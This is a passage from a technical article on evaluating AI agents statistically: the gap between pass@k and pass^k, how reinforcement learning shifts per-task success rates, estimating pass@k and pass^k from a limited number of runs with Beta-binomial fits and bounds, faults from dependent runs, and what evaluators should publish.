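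The largest drop in the chance of success usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one run on a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, a file search at the sixth step led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it. In 30 of the 47 runs, however, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps.

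An unreliable grader could also have produced mixed results, but when the researchers graded 46 of the agent's solutions a second time, each got the same result as before.

*Bank-World* describes a mistake that an agent repeated in every run. In one task, the agent must divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. One partner is also owed $275 by a third party, and this claim counts towards that partner's share. Gemini left out the claim and made the same wrong payments in all eight attempts, while Opus 5.5 and Sol passed all eight. The task adds to the spread of p for all three models but not to their gaps between pass@k and pass^k.

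Three of the four models had mixed results on another *Bank-World* task, settling a truck sale. The agent has to divide the money correctly, obtain approval and report accurately whether the bank has released its claim on the truck. Opus 5.5 divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but met the reporting requirement in only four, and it passed the whole task twice. Sol met the reporting requirement every time but divided the money correctly only twice, and it never passed the whole task.

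When a task has several requirements, an agent can be good at each of them and still pass some attempts and fail others. If it met each of five requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 59% of attempts.

### Comparing one benchmark with another

The gap between pass@k and pass^k grows with k, so a gap from 20 runs is not comparable with a gap from 4. The chance that two runs of the same task have different outcomes does not depend on k. The next table lists this chance for eight agents, along with their measured scores and the pooled formula's predictions. Where the published figures do not determine the chance exactly, the table shows the range they allow.

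| Benchmark and agent | k | pass@1 | pass@k | Pooled pass@k | pass^k | Pooled pass^k | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% | 55.2% | 17.0% | 9–12% |
| CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% | 52.8% | 20.3% | 13–17% |
| Bank-World multi-turn, GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 42.5% | 56.0% | 98.8% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Bank-World multi-turn, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 44.0% | 72.0% | 99.0% | 8.0% | 0.1% | 29% |
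| SWE-Bench-Verified (150 tasks), Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 68% | 81.3% | 100.0% | 51.3% | 4.6% | 10–12% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (150 tasks), Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 34% | 56.7% | 96.4% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 17–21% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (500 tasks), Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 11–15% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (500 tasks), DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 15–21% |

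Across the eight rows, the pooled formula overstates pass@k by 19 to 43 points and understates pass^k by 8 to 47 points.

Astra's runs rarely disagree on either Thinkingbox-Bench (7%) or CWE-bench (9–12%), which suggests that consistency depends partly on the model. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for this, and Opus 5.5 provides evidence against it. Its runs disagree about twice as often on Bank-World's multi-turn tasks as on CWE-bench.

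The benchmarks also differ in what they count as a failure:

- CWE-bench counts an attempt as failed if the model's provider declines the request, for example because a safety filter blocks it. If the filter always blocks a task, p is 0 there, however capable the model is.
- Thinkingbox-Bench depends on a simulated user who sometimes invents facts. Automated judges flagged 6% of the user's follow-up messages in an audit, from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 24% in those with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged messages. Such slips could make some models look less consistent than they are.
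- Bank-World relies partly on a language model to grade the work. When a second model graded the same multi-turn attempts, the two agreed on 98.6% of full passes and failures. Even rare disagreements matter for pass^8, because one changed grade is enough to remove a task from the group with eight passes.

A task that one agent never solves may be easy for another. On CWE-bench, Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never solved. Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and a third leading agent, Muse Wonder, together solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, compared with 198 for Opus 5.5 alone. Some of the tasks in each agent's lower tail are therefore there because of that agent's limitations, not because they are hard for every agent.

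### What 25 tasks cannot show

In each Bank-World setting, each task accounts for 4 percentage points of pass@8 and pass^8. Sol solved 8 of the 25 single-turn tasks every time, for a pass^8 of 32%. If those tasks were a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the pool's pass^8 would run from about 17% to 52%.

Gemini may still have some reliable skills, even though its pass^8 on the same 25 tasks was 0. Even if pass^8 across the wider pool of tasks were as high as 11%, 5% of 25-task samples would contain no task with eight successes. A Beta distribution with Gemini's average and spread has a pass^8 of about 8%, and about 12% of 25-task samples drawn from it would contain no such task.

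Small benchmarks can also miss a rare kind of task. If 3% of the tasks in a pool are nearly impossible for an agent, a sample of 25 tasks has a 47% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 507 would contain about 15. Running the same 25 tasks more times would give a more precise estimate of each p but would not add the missing kind of task.

A large spread in success rates between tasks makes the average less certain. Sol and Grok each made 200 attempts on the multi-turn tasks, but the 95% interval for pass@1 runs from 25.5% to 59.5% for Sol and from 27.5% to 45.5% for Grok. Sol's interval is wider because it solves some tasks nearly always and others never, so its average depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. *Bank-World* therefore treats the differences between models on these tasks as inconclusive.

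A larger benchmark narrows these intervals but does not make its tasks representative. The 507 tasks of Thinkingbox-Bench are synthetic versions of cases from a private collection, and the paper does not claim that they are a random sample of office work. The same agent's pass^20 could be much higher at a company with mostly routine requests and much lower at a company with mostly unusual ones.

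## How training changes the distribution

Further training can raise a model's pass@1 through higher success rates on tasks it already solved sometimes, occasional success on tasks it never solved before, or gains on some tasks that outweigh losses on others. These changes affect pass@k, pass^k and the gap between them differently.

Training that raises a partly solved task's success rate towards 1 mainly increases pass^k. If the success rate goes from 0.6 to 0.95, pass^20 rises from almost 0 to 0.36. Pass@20 was already almost 1, so the gap at k = 20 narrows from 1.00 to 0.64.

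When training makes an unsolved task occasionally solvable, it mainly raises pass@k. If p goes from 0 to 0.05, pass@1 rises by only 0.05, but pass@20 rises to 0.64. Because pass^20 stays at practically 0, the gap also widens from 0 to 0.64. The gap for a single task is widest at p = 0.5, so training widens it by moving p towards 0.5 and narrows it by moving p away.

If training doesn't lower the success rate p on any task, neither pass@k nor pass^k can fall at any k. So if pass@k is lower after training, the model has become worse at some tasks, even if its average success rate has improved.

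### An invented example of gains and losses

Suppose that a model has a success rate of p = 0.3 on every task before training. After training, its success rate is p = 0.9 on half of the tasks and p = 0 on the other half.

| k | pass@k before | pass@k after | pass^k before | pass^k after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.090 | 0.405 | 0.420 | 0.090 |
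| 5 | 0.832 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.295 | 0.830 | 0.205 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.999 | 0.439 |

Pass@1 rises because half of the tasks gain 0.6 and the other half lose only 0.3. But the untrained model has a higher pass@k from k = 2 onwards. With 20 attempts, it solves nearly every task at least once, while the trained model can solve at most half, however many attempts it gets. The trained model is far more consistent on that half, so its pass^20 is 0.061, compared with about 3 in 100 billion before training.

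The fall in pass@20 and nearly all of the rise in pass^20 come from the spread in success rate between tasks, which grew from 0 to 0.20, rather than from the higher average. If training had raised every task from 0.3 to 0.45, pass@20 would have risen to 0.99999 and pass^20 would have been only about one in ten million.

### Why reinforcement learning works on partly solved tasks

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each training task, a program checks the results, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for attempts at the same task. If all the attempts at a task succeed or all fail, every attempt scores zero and none is reinforced.

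The chance that a group has mixed results equals the task's gap between pass@k and pass^k, where k is the group size. In groups of eight, a task with p = 0.3 gives mixed results 94% of the time. A task with p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 does so 8% of the time, and a task with p = 0 never does. The algorithm therefore learns mostly from the tasks that create the gap, and it learns less from each of them as p approaches 1.

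### Qwen3.8-27B before and after training

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version fine-tuned by GRPO on Thinkingbox-Bench, with 20 attempts per task. Average success rose in all five business areas. The table also shows how many tasks had an observed success rate that rose, fell or stayed the same.

| Business area | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Tasks improved | Tasks degraded | Tasks unchanged |
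|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 53.4% | 62.7% | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Consulting | 45.7% | 54.5% | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 45 | 16 | 37 |
| Bank | 47.9% | 62.4% | 69 | 28 | 7 |
| All | 51.7% | 60.8% | 291 | 126 | 90 |

The fine-tuned model's advantage in pass@k shrank as k grew. The 95% interval for the difference included zero at k = 5 and k = 20, and pass@20 was almost the same before and after training. The point estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 were higher after training. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

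The standard errors of pass@1 in *One Success Isn't Reliability* support this conclusion. They imply that the variance in success rate between tasks rose from 0.117 to 0.138, while the chance that two runs of the same task disagree fell from 27% to 20%. By these estimates, pass@2 rose from 65% to 71%, and pass^2 rose from 38% to 51%.

A Beta distribution with the same average and spread as the tasks' success rates has a pass@20 of 90% before training and 89% after, so the larger spread cancels the effect of the higher average. Its pass^20 rises from 12% to 27%, but both values are probably too high, since the base model's measured pass^20 was 7.5%.

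Of the 54 tasks that the base model never solved, the fine-tuned model solved 19 at least once. These successes are weak evidence of new abilities. A model fails all 20 attempts at a task with p = 0.03 54% of the time, so the base model would probably have solved some of the 19 in a second set of runs. Because pass@20 hardly changed, the fine-tuned model must also have failed every attempt at some tasks that the base model had solved.

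Chance also affects the counts of improved and degraded tasks. If a task's p stays at 0.5, the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard deviation of about three successes. An approximate 95% interval for the change excluded zero on 164 tasks, far more than the roughly 25 expected from chance alone. However, Milletarì and Kundu do not separate these 164 into gains and losses.

The choice of training tasks limits what the comparison can show about unsolved tasks. The researchers trained the model on 187 tasks that were not in the benchmark. They first estimated the base model's p on each candidate task, then left out those whose p was probably below 0.08 or above 0.90. The training tasks were therefore ones the base model already solved some of the time, which makes a gain in consistency the most likely result.

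The comparison covers one model and one training run. The researchers tested the "best checkpoint", saved at step 50, but do not say how they chose it. If they chose it by its benchmark score, the measured gain is somewhat too large. They also give no uncertainty interval for the difference in pass^k between the two models.

### New abilities or more consistent ones?

A dispute over results of this kind began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models had a higher pass@1, but the base models had a higher pass@k once k reached the tens or hundreds. With a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the base version led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues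 concluded that current training methods help a model find solutions it could already produce, but don't add new ways of reasoning.

They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Over 450 steps, its pass@1 on 821 unseen problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of that decline came between steps 150 and 450, when pass@256 fell by more than 4 points and pass@1 rose by only 3.

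Training moved the success rates on individual problems toward 0 or 1, as in the invented example but less sharply. On Minerva, a trained model had more problems with a success rate of 0 or near 1, and fewer with low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the untrained model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the untrained model missed, but missed four that the untrained model solved.

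Training also makes a model's answers less varied, which could lower pass@k by itself. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, a method called distillation, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

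Some of Yue and colleagues' results do not fit the general pattern. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms, and on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, all six trained versions had a slightly higher pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%) than the base model (96.2%). They also leave open whether models trained on a larger scale could overtake the base model at large k.

Dragoi and colleagues object that pass@k at large k rewards guessing. In one set of probability problems, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and the untrained model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Picking one of the 30 values at random each time would solve nearly 99% of such problems within 128 attempts. On test problems unlike those used in training, the untrained model succeeded in at least 20% of its attempts on 15% of the problems, while each of five trained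 models did so on 20% to 34%.

Guessing does not explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, yet the curves also crossed on programming problems. The researchers also read the untrained model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one answer with sound reasoning. A success rate above 20% does not prove a new ability either, because training could have raised it from 5%.

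Wang and colleagues give a reason why training could make unsolved tasks solvable. If a task has five steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.002. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model completes the task with probability 0.17. A model can practise the steps in easier tasks, and so improve on a task that gives GRPO almost no successes to reinforce.

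To test this, they trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on these longer problems correlated strongly (coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96) with the product of the success rates on their steps. They report that training made some previously unsolved problems solvable but made models worse at others, including some single operations.

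Whether the improvement on the five-step task counts as a new ability depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues treat a model as incapable of a task when p is below about 0.023, a threshold based on 128 attempts without a success. The untrained model's p is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, which would give it a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on some benchmarks, so they would probably say the untrained model could already solve this task.

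*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training tends to stay within the base model's limits, because problems with no correct attempt provide nothing to reinforce. It claims that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can overcome this. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model failed to solve, given the same large number of attempts.

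### What a crossing of the curves leaves open

When a trained model has a higher pass@k than its base model at k = 1 but a lower one at larger k, training must have lowered p on some tasks, though it may have added abilities on others. If a model gains the ability to solve 5% of a benchmark and loses the ability to solve another 10%, its pass@k at large k falls by 5 points.

A trained model's pass@k curve can also stay above the untrained model's even if training added no new abilities. If training raises p from 0.001 to 0.5 on every task, the trained model leads at any k an evaluator is likely to use, but the untrained model would have solved about 98% of those tasks given 4,000 attempts at each.

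A crossing also does not show that the trained model has lost an ability completely. Suppose that p on the neglected half of the invented benchmark had fallen to 0.01 instead of 0. The untrained model would still lead from k = 2, and the trained model's pass@20 would be only 0.59. But the trained model's pass@256 would be 0.96, so it could still solve nearly all of the tasks, although it would solve those in the neglected half much less often than the untrained model.

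Success counts on individual tasks would be better evidence. The clearest sign of a new ability would be a task that the untrained model never solves in thousands of attempts and the trained model solves repeatedly through sound reasoning. Researchers would still have to agree on how low the success rate p must be before they say a model cannot solve a task.

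## Estimating the distribution from a limited number of runs

An evaluator can't observe a task's success probability p, only how many runs succeed. One run per task gives an estimate of the average p but no information about how much p varies between tasks. For example, about half of the runs succeed if every task has a p of 0.5, but also if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

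Two runs per task are enough to estimate the spread, because the share of tasks on which they disagree estimates twice the run-to-run variance. With n runs per task, an evaluator can also compare the observed success rates, r = c/n, where c is the number of successes. These rates differ more between tasks than the true probabilities do. Milletarì and Kundu derive how much more:

variance of observed rates = σ² + (run-to-run variance)/n

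If every task has a p of 0.5, five runs per task give observed rates with a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05. That is a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between tasks that do not differ at all. To correct for this, the evaluator subtracts an estimate of the second term. For a single task, r(1 − r)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p)/n, so:

estimate of σ² = sample variance of the rates − average of r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

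In this example, r(1 − r) averages 0.2 over many tasks, so subtracting 0.2/4 = 0.05 removes all of the apparent spread. With few tasks, the estimate can be slightly negative, which means the rates vary no more than they would by chance alone.

### What goes wrong with observed rates

The plug-in estimator replaces the true success rate p with the observed rate in the formulas for pass@k and pass^k. Suppose a task has p = 0.5 and the evaluator runs it twice. The observed rate is 0 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2, and 1 with probability 1/4. The plug-in estimate therefore averages 0.375 for pass^2, where the true value is 0.25, and 0.625 for pass@2, where the true value is 0.75. The estimated gap averages 0.25, half the true gap. In general, with n runs, the plug-in gap at k = 2 averages (1 − 1/n) times the true gap.

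The direction of the bias follows from Jensen's inequality. Chance variation in the observed rates acts like extra spread between tasks, which raises the estimate of pass^k, lowers the estimate of pass@k and narrows the gap between them. Milletarì and Kundu add that the plug-in estimate of pass^k amounts to drawing k runs with replacement from the n recorded ones. One lucky run can then count as several independent successes.

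The bias can be severe when k is larger than n. The unbiased estimators do not exist in that case, but the plug-in formula still produces a number. For example, a task with p = 0.9 succeeds in all of its runs 59% of the time when n = 5. The plug-in estimate of its pass^60 is then 1, but the true value is about 0.002.

Tasks with no successes cause the opposite problem. A task with a p of 0.1 fails eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, and a task with a p of 0.31 still does so 5% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks. (AI agents ran these experiments and wrote the text.) The agent solved 83 tasks in none of the runs and 10 in all of them. Some of the 83 may be impossible for the agent, and it might solve others one time in ten. The usual standard error formula gives zero for all 93 of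 these tasks because each task's eight results were identical, even though the true success rates are still uncertain.

Even thousands of runs per problem do not fully determine the distribution. In Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. If p is 0 for all 87, the model's pass@1000 is 28.7%. Singh and Singh also tried the common adjustment of adding half a success and half a failure to each count, which gives about 32%.

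### Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts

Instead of estimating each p separately, an evaluator can estimate the distribution that the tasks' success probabilities come from. The usual method has four steps:

1. Record the number of runs n and the number of successes c for each task. The number of runs may differ between tasks.
2. Assume that p follows a Beta distribution with unknown α and β. Averaging the binomial chance of c successes over that distribution gives C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β), which is called the beta-binomial distribution.
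3. Multiply these chances over all tasks and find the α and β that make the product largest.
4. Put α and β into the closed forms for pass@k and pass^k, which accept any k.

Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks twice each. Both runs succeed on 40 tasks, both fail on 40, and the two disagree on 20. The average success rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The run-to-run variance is half the fraction of tasks on which the runs disagree, or 0.1. The remaining 0.15 is variance between tasks, which is 0.6 of the total. Setting 1/(α + β + 1) to 0.6 gives α = β = 1/3. This Beta distribution reproduces the observed 40, 20 and 40 exactly, so no other choice of α and β can fit better. Its pass@8 is 0.75 and its pass^8 is 0.25, whereas the plug-in estimates are 0.60 and 0.40.

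*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) recommends this method for predicting pass@k from few runs. The common alternative fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k at small k and extends it to larger k. The paper argues that the fitted points all come from the same counts, so their errors are neither independent nor equal in size. The slope at small k may also differ from the slope at larger k. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

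They also choose tasks adaptively, giving each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. The likelihood in step 3 remains valid because the choice of task depends only on results already seen. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of runs for a task is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which peaks at p = 1/(2k). Estimating pass@100 therefore requires the most runs on tasks with p near 0.005. By symmetry, estimating pass^100 requires the most runs on tasks with p near 0.995, so concentrating runs on the hardest tasks is a poor way to measure reliability.

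### How accurate the forecasts are

Tironi and colleagues tested the approach on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded runs per task. They fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to a random subset of the runs and compared its forecasts with unbiased estimates from all 80. The table gives the average error at k = 60, in percentage points, when the fit used five runs per task.

| Tasks | pass@60, plug-in | pass@60, mixture | pass^60, plug-in | pass^60, mixture |
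|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions, first set (80 combinations) | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics competitions, second set (20 combinations) | 8.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| Graduate-level science (4 combinations) | 17.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The science set did best, probably because it has 3,600 questions, while each mathematics benchmark has 30 to 53. With 30 tasks and five runs, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, but all 60 intervals that Tironi and colleagues checked on one competition contained the reference value.

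Direct counting is better once the number of runs reaches k. With 60 runs per task on the first set, direct counting with the unbiased estimators was off by 1.2 points for pass@60 and 1.5 for pass^60, compared with 1.7 and 2.0 for the mixture. This comparison somewhat favors direct counting, because the reference value comes from applying the same estimators to those 60 runs and 20 more. But the mixture can also have error that more runs do not remove, because the true distribution may not be a mixture of a few Betas.

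The selected mixture was a single Beta 95% of the time. The number of runs limits how many Betas a mixture can include. A mixture of H Betas has 3H − 1 free parameters, and n runs per task can determine at most n parameters, so five runs allow at most two Betas.

Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k for larger values of k, up to 1,000, on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, and checked the forecasts against 10,000 samples per problem. Their forecasts were closer to the measured values than those from the straight-line method or an earlier way of fitting a beta distribution. They could not tell how much of the improvement on these data came from the choice of tasks to rerun. The clearest evidence that this choice helps comes from simulated benchmarks with a few very hard tasks.

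A single Beta distribution can fit poorly when many tasks have a p at or near 0. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared fitted distributions on three programming benchmarks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* and found that including a separate group of tasks with p = 0 was particularly informative in that case.

### Different tails behind the same counts

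Every forecast beyond the observed number of runs depends on an assumption about the tails. For the 100 tasks with two runs each, the Beta distribution with α = β = 1/3 fits the counts exactly, but so do two simpler distributions. In one, p is 0.8 for 62.5% of tasks and 0 for the rest. In the other, p is 0.2 for 62.5% of tasks and 1 for the rest. In all three, both runs succeed on 40% of tasks and both fail on 40%.

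| Distribution | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@20 | pass^20 | pass@100 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% at 0.8, the rest at 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.007 | 0.625 | 0.000 |
| Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.814 | 0.186 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 62.5% at 0.2, the rest at 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.993 | 0.375 | 1.000 | 0.375 |

Of all the distributions that give these two-run results, those in the first and last rows have the most extreme values of both metrics at every larger k. With these results, pass@100 could therefore be anywhere between 0.625 and 1.

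Testing more tasks would not narrow that range, since it would only make the estimates of 40%, 20% and 40% more precise. A third run per task would help, because all three runs would succeed on 32% of tasks under the first distribution, 35% under the second and 38% under the third.

Singh and Singh prove that, for any number n of runs per task, the success counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, and nothing else about the distribution. These averages determine pass@k and pass^k for k up to n, but usually not for larger k. An exception is a benchmark where two runs of the same task always have the same outcome. Every p must then be 0 or 1, so both metrics are known at every k.

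To see how wide the range is in practice, Singh and Singh took Brown and colleagues' data, treated the success rates over 10,000 samples as the true ones, and calculated what an evaluator with only 16 runs per task could conclude about pass@1000. They assumed an unlimited supply of similar tasks, so the only limitation was the number of runs per task.

| Model and benchmark | Lowest possible pass@1000 | Reference value | Highest possible pass@1000 |
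|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 83.2% | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 92.5% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 22.5% | 28.7% | 49.7% |

With 64 runs per task, the range for Llama-3-8B on MATH shrinks to between 93.2% and 93.4%. Real evaluators also have a limited number of tasks, and a cruder bound covers that case without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If Q is the chance that n runs of a random task all fail, the share of tasks still unsolved after k runs lies between Q^(k/n) and Q. For about 128 tasks like the MATH problems and 16 runs each, this bound typically gives a 95% interval of 58% to almost 100% for the smaller model's pass@1000.

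A fitted Beta gives a single estimate inside or near such a range, but it can be wrong. Singh and Singh fitted one to 64 runs per task and estimated that the smaller model would leave 8.7% of MATH problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with a best estimate of 6.6% from the full data. On GSM8K, the fit gave 0.001% instead of 0.21%, about 200 times too low. All but one of the GSM8K problems had a p above 0.2, and the remaining one had a p of about 0.0013. A smooth curve fitted to so many easy problems assigns almost no probability to a very hard one. The error in the pass@1000 forecast is only 0.2 percentage points, so it matters mainly to someone who needs to know how many tasks will stay unsolved.

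The same limit applies to pass^k at the other end of the distribution. A task with a p of 0.999 succeeds in all 16 runs about 98% of the time, so 16 runs can hardly distinguish it from a task with a p of 1, even though its pass^1000 is 0.37 rather than 1.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these methods assume that the runs of a task are independent and have the same success probability p. Several common evaluation faults violate this assumption.

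A provider or test program may cache its answer to a request and return it when the same request arrives again, so ten runs of a task can be one run copied ten times. If every task has a p of 0.5, the evaluator then measures a pass@10 and a pass^10 of about 0.5 each, although the true values are 0.999 and 0.001. Each task appears to always succeed or always fail, so the estimated spread in p between tasks is as large as the average allows.

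A coding agent may leave a patch or notes in a shared folder that the next run can read. That run's chance of success then depends on earlier runs, and the success count mixes fresh attempts with assisted ones. Some systems pass information between attempts on purpose, for example by showing a model the error messages from its last attempt. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods because 1 − (1 − p)^k does not describe them.

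Suppose a provider updates a model halfway through ten runs, and the success rate p on some task falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The unbiased estimator of pass^2 averages over all pairs of runs, including pairs with one run from before the update and one from after, and gives 0.35 on average. But a customer who makes two requests after the update has a 0.09 chance that both succeed.

Suppose a task's success rate p is 0.9 with one wording of the prompt and 0.5 with another. If each attempt uses one of the two wordings at random, p is 0.7 and pass^5 is 0.7^5, or 0.17. If each user picks one wording at random and keeps it for all five attempts, pass^5 is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.5^5, or 0.31. In the second case, wording acts like a difference between tasks. Both numbers are correct for their own case, so an evaluator has to state which case the runs represent.

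Tironi and colleagues use the same Beta fit to measure how much a prompt's wording affects scores, fitting it across prompts instead of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts from only 300 graded answers. The estimate had an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for an established method using the same answers.

Prompts can also change without anyone noticing. Nguyen describes a local test system that labelled the results of tool calls differently from the official scorer, so the model received different text. Every run still finished and got a grade. Nguyen's agents tested four differences of this kind and detected no effect on the success rate. The largest estimated change was a fall of 2.1 points (95% interval −4.4 to +0.4).

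The order of the results can reveal some of these faults. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, a task with six successes in ten runs is equally likely to show them in any order. Successes that cluster in the later runs of many tasks suggest that the runs share state or that the service changed. This check cannot detect a cache that returns the same answer every time, because every run then has the same result, but identical transcripts would reveal it.

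### Error bars that respect tasks

More runs of the same tasks do not replace more tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error of the average success rate is 2.5 points if the 400 runs are treated as 400 independent tasks, and 7.3 points if the runs of each task are treated as a cluster. Further runs would keep shrinking the first figure, but the second could not fall much below 7 with only 20 tasks.

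With n runs per task, the first calculation underestimates the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × (between-task share). Zhou and colleagues measured a median share of 0.74 on programming problems. At that share, five runs per task give a factor of about 4, so the reported standard error is about half of what it should be.

For pass@k and pass^k, the evaluator can compute the unbiased estimate for each task, take the standard deviation of these estimates across tasks, and divide by the square root of the number of tasks. The resulting standard error covers both the choice of tasks and the chance variation within them. Someone who cares only about those particular tasks needs only the variation within tasks, which is 2.0 points for the average in the simulation. If tasks come in families, the standard error should be clustered by family. Nguyen, for instance, groups coding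 tasks by repository, because tasks from the same repository tend to succeed and fail together.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, analyze several agents together, starting from a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. On AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the results varied more than expected from this model and binomial chance. The fit improved markedly when they let p vary around the predicted value, with a parameter κ that controls how closely p clusters around it. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. The extra variation could come from attempts influencing one another, but it also arises when an agent is unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

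### What to publish

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is a table with the number of runs, n, and the number of successes for each task. Readers can then compute both metrics at any k up to n, fit their own distribution, compare two agents task by task and check the error bars. If the tasks are confidential, the number of tasks with each number of successes from 0 to n is enough to compute both metrics, but not to compare agents task by task. The release should also include the order and dates of the runs. It should describe the exact set-up too, because a new prompt or scoring rule changes p.

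Evaluators should report pass@k and pass^k together, at the same k and with errors clustered by task. When k exceeds n, the number of runs per task, Singh and Singh ask evaluators to distinguish between direct measurements from the runs, the range of values consistent with the counts, and predictions from a fitted model.

A graph of Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a success rate p of at least τ, shows the whole distribution. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at each threshold τ. A task counts toward the curve at every threshold up to its p, and the weights of those thresholds add up to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the task's pass@k.

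The table shows the calculation for k = 10 on the benchmark where 20% of tasks have a success rate of 0.95, 60% have 0.3 and 20% have 0.02. For each range of thresholds, the second column gives the height of the Cover@τ curve, and the last two columns give the total weight that pass@10 and pass^10 put on that range.

| Thresholds τ | Cover@τ | Weight in pass@10 | Weight in pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
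| 0 to 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.000 |
| 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.789 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.599 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.401 |

Multiplying the heights by the weights and summing gives a pass@10 of 0.820 and a pass^10 of 0.120, the same values as averaging over the tasks. The average threshold is 1/(k + 1) under the pass@k weights and k/(k + 1) under the pass^k weights, so at k = 10, pass@k depends mostly on the curve at low thresholds and pass^k on the curve at high thresholds.

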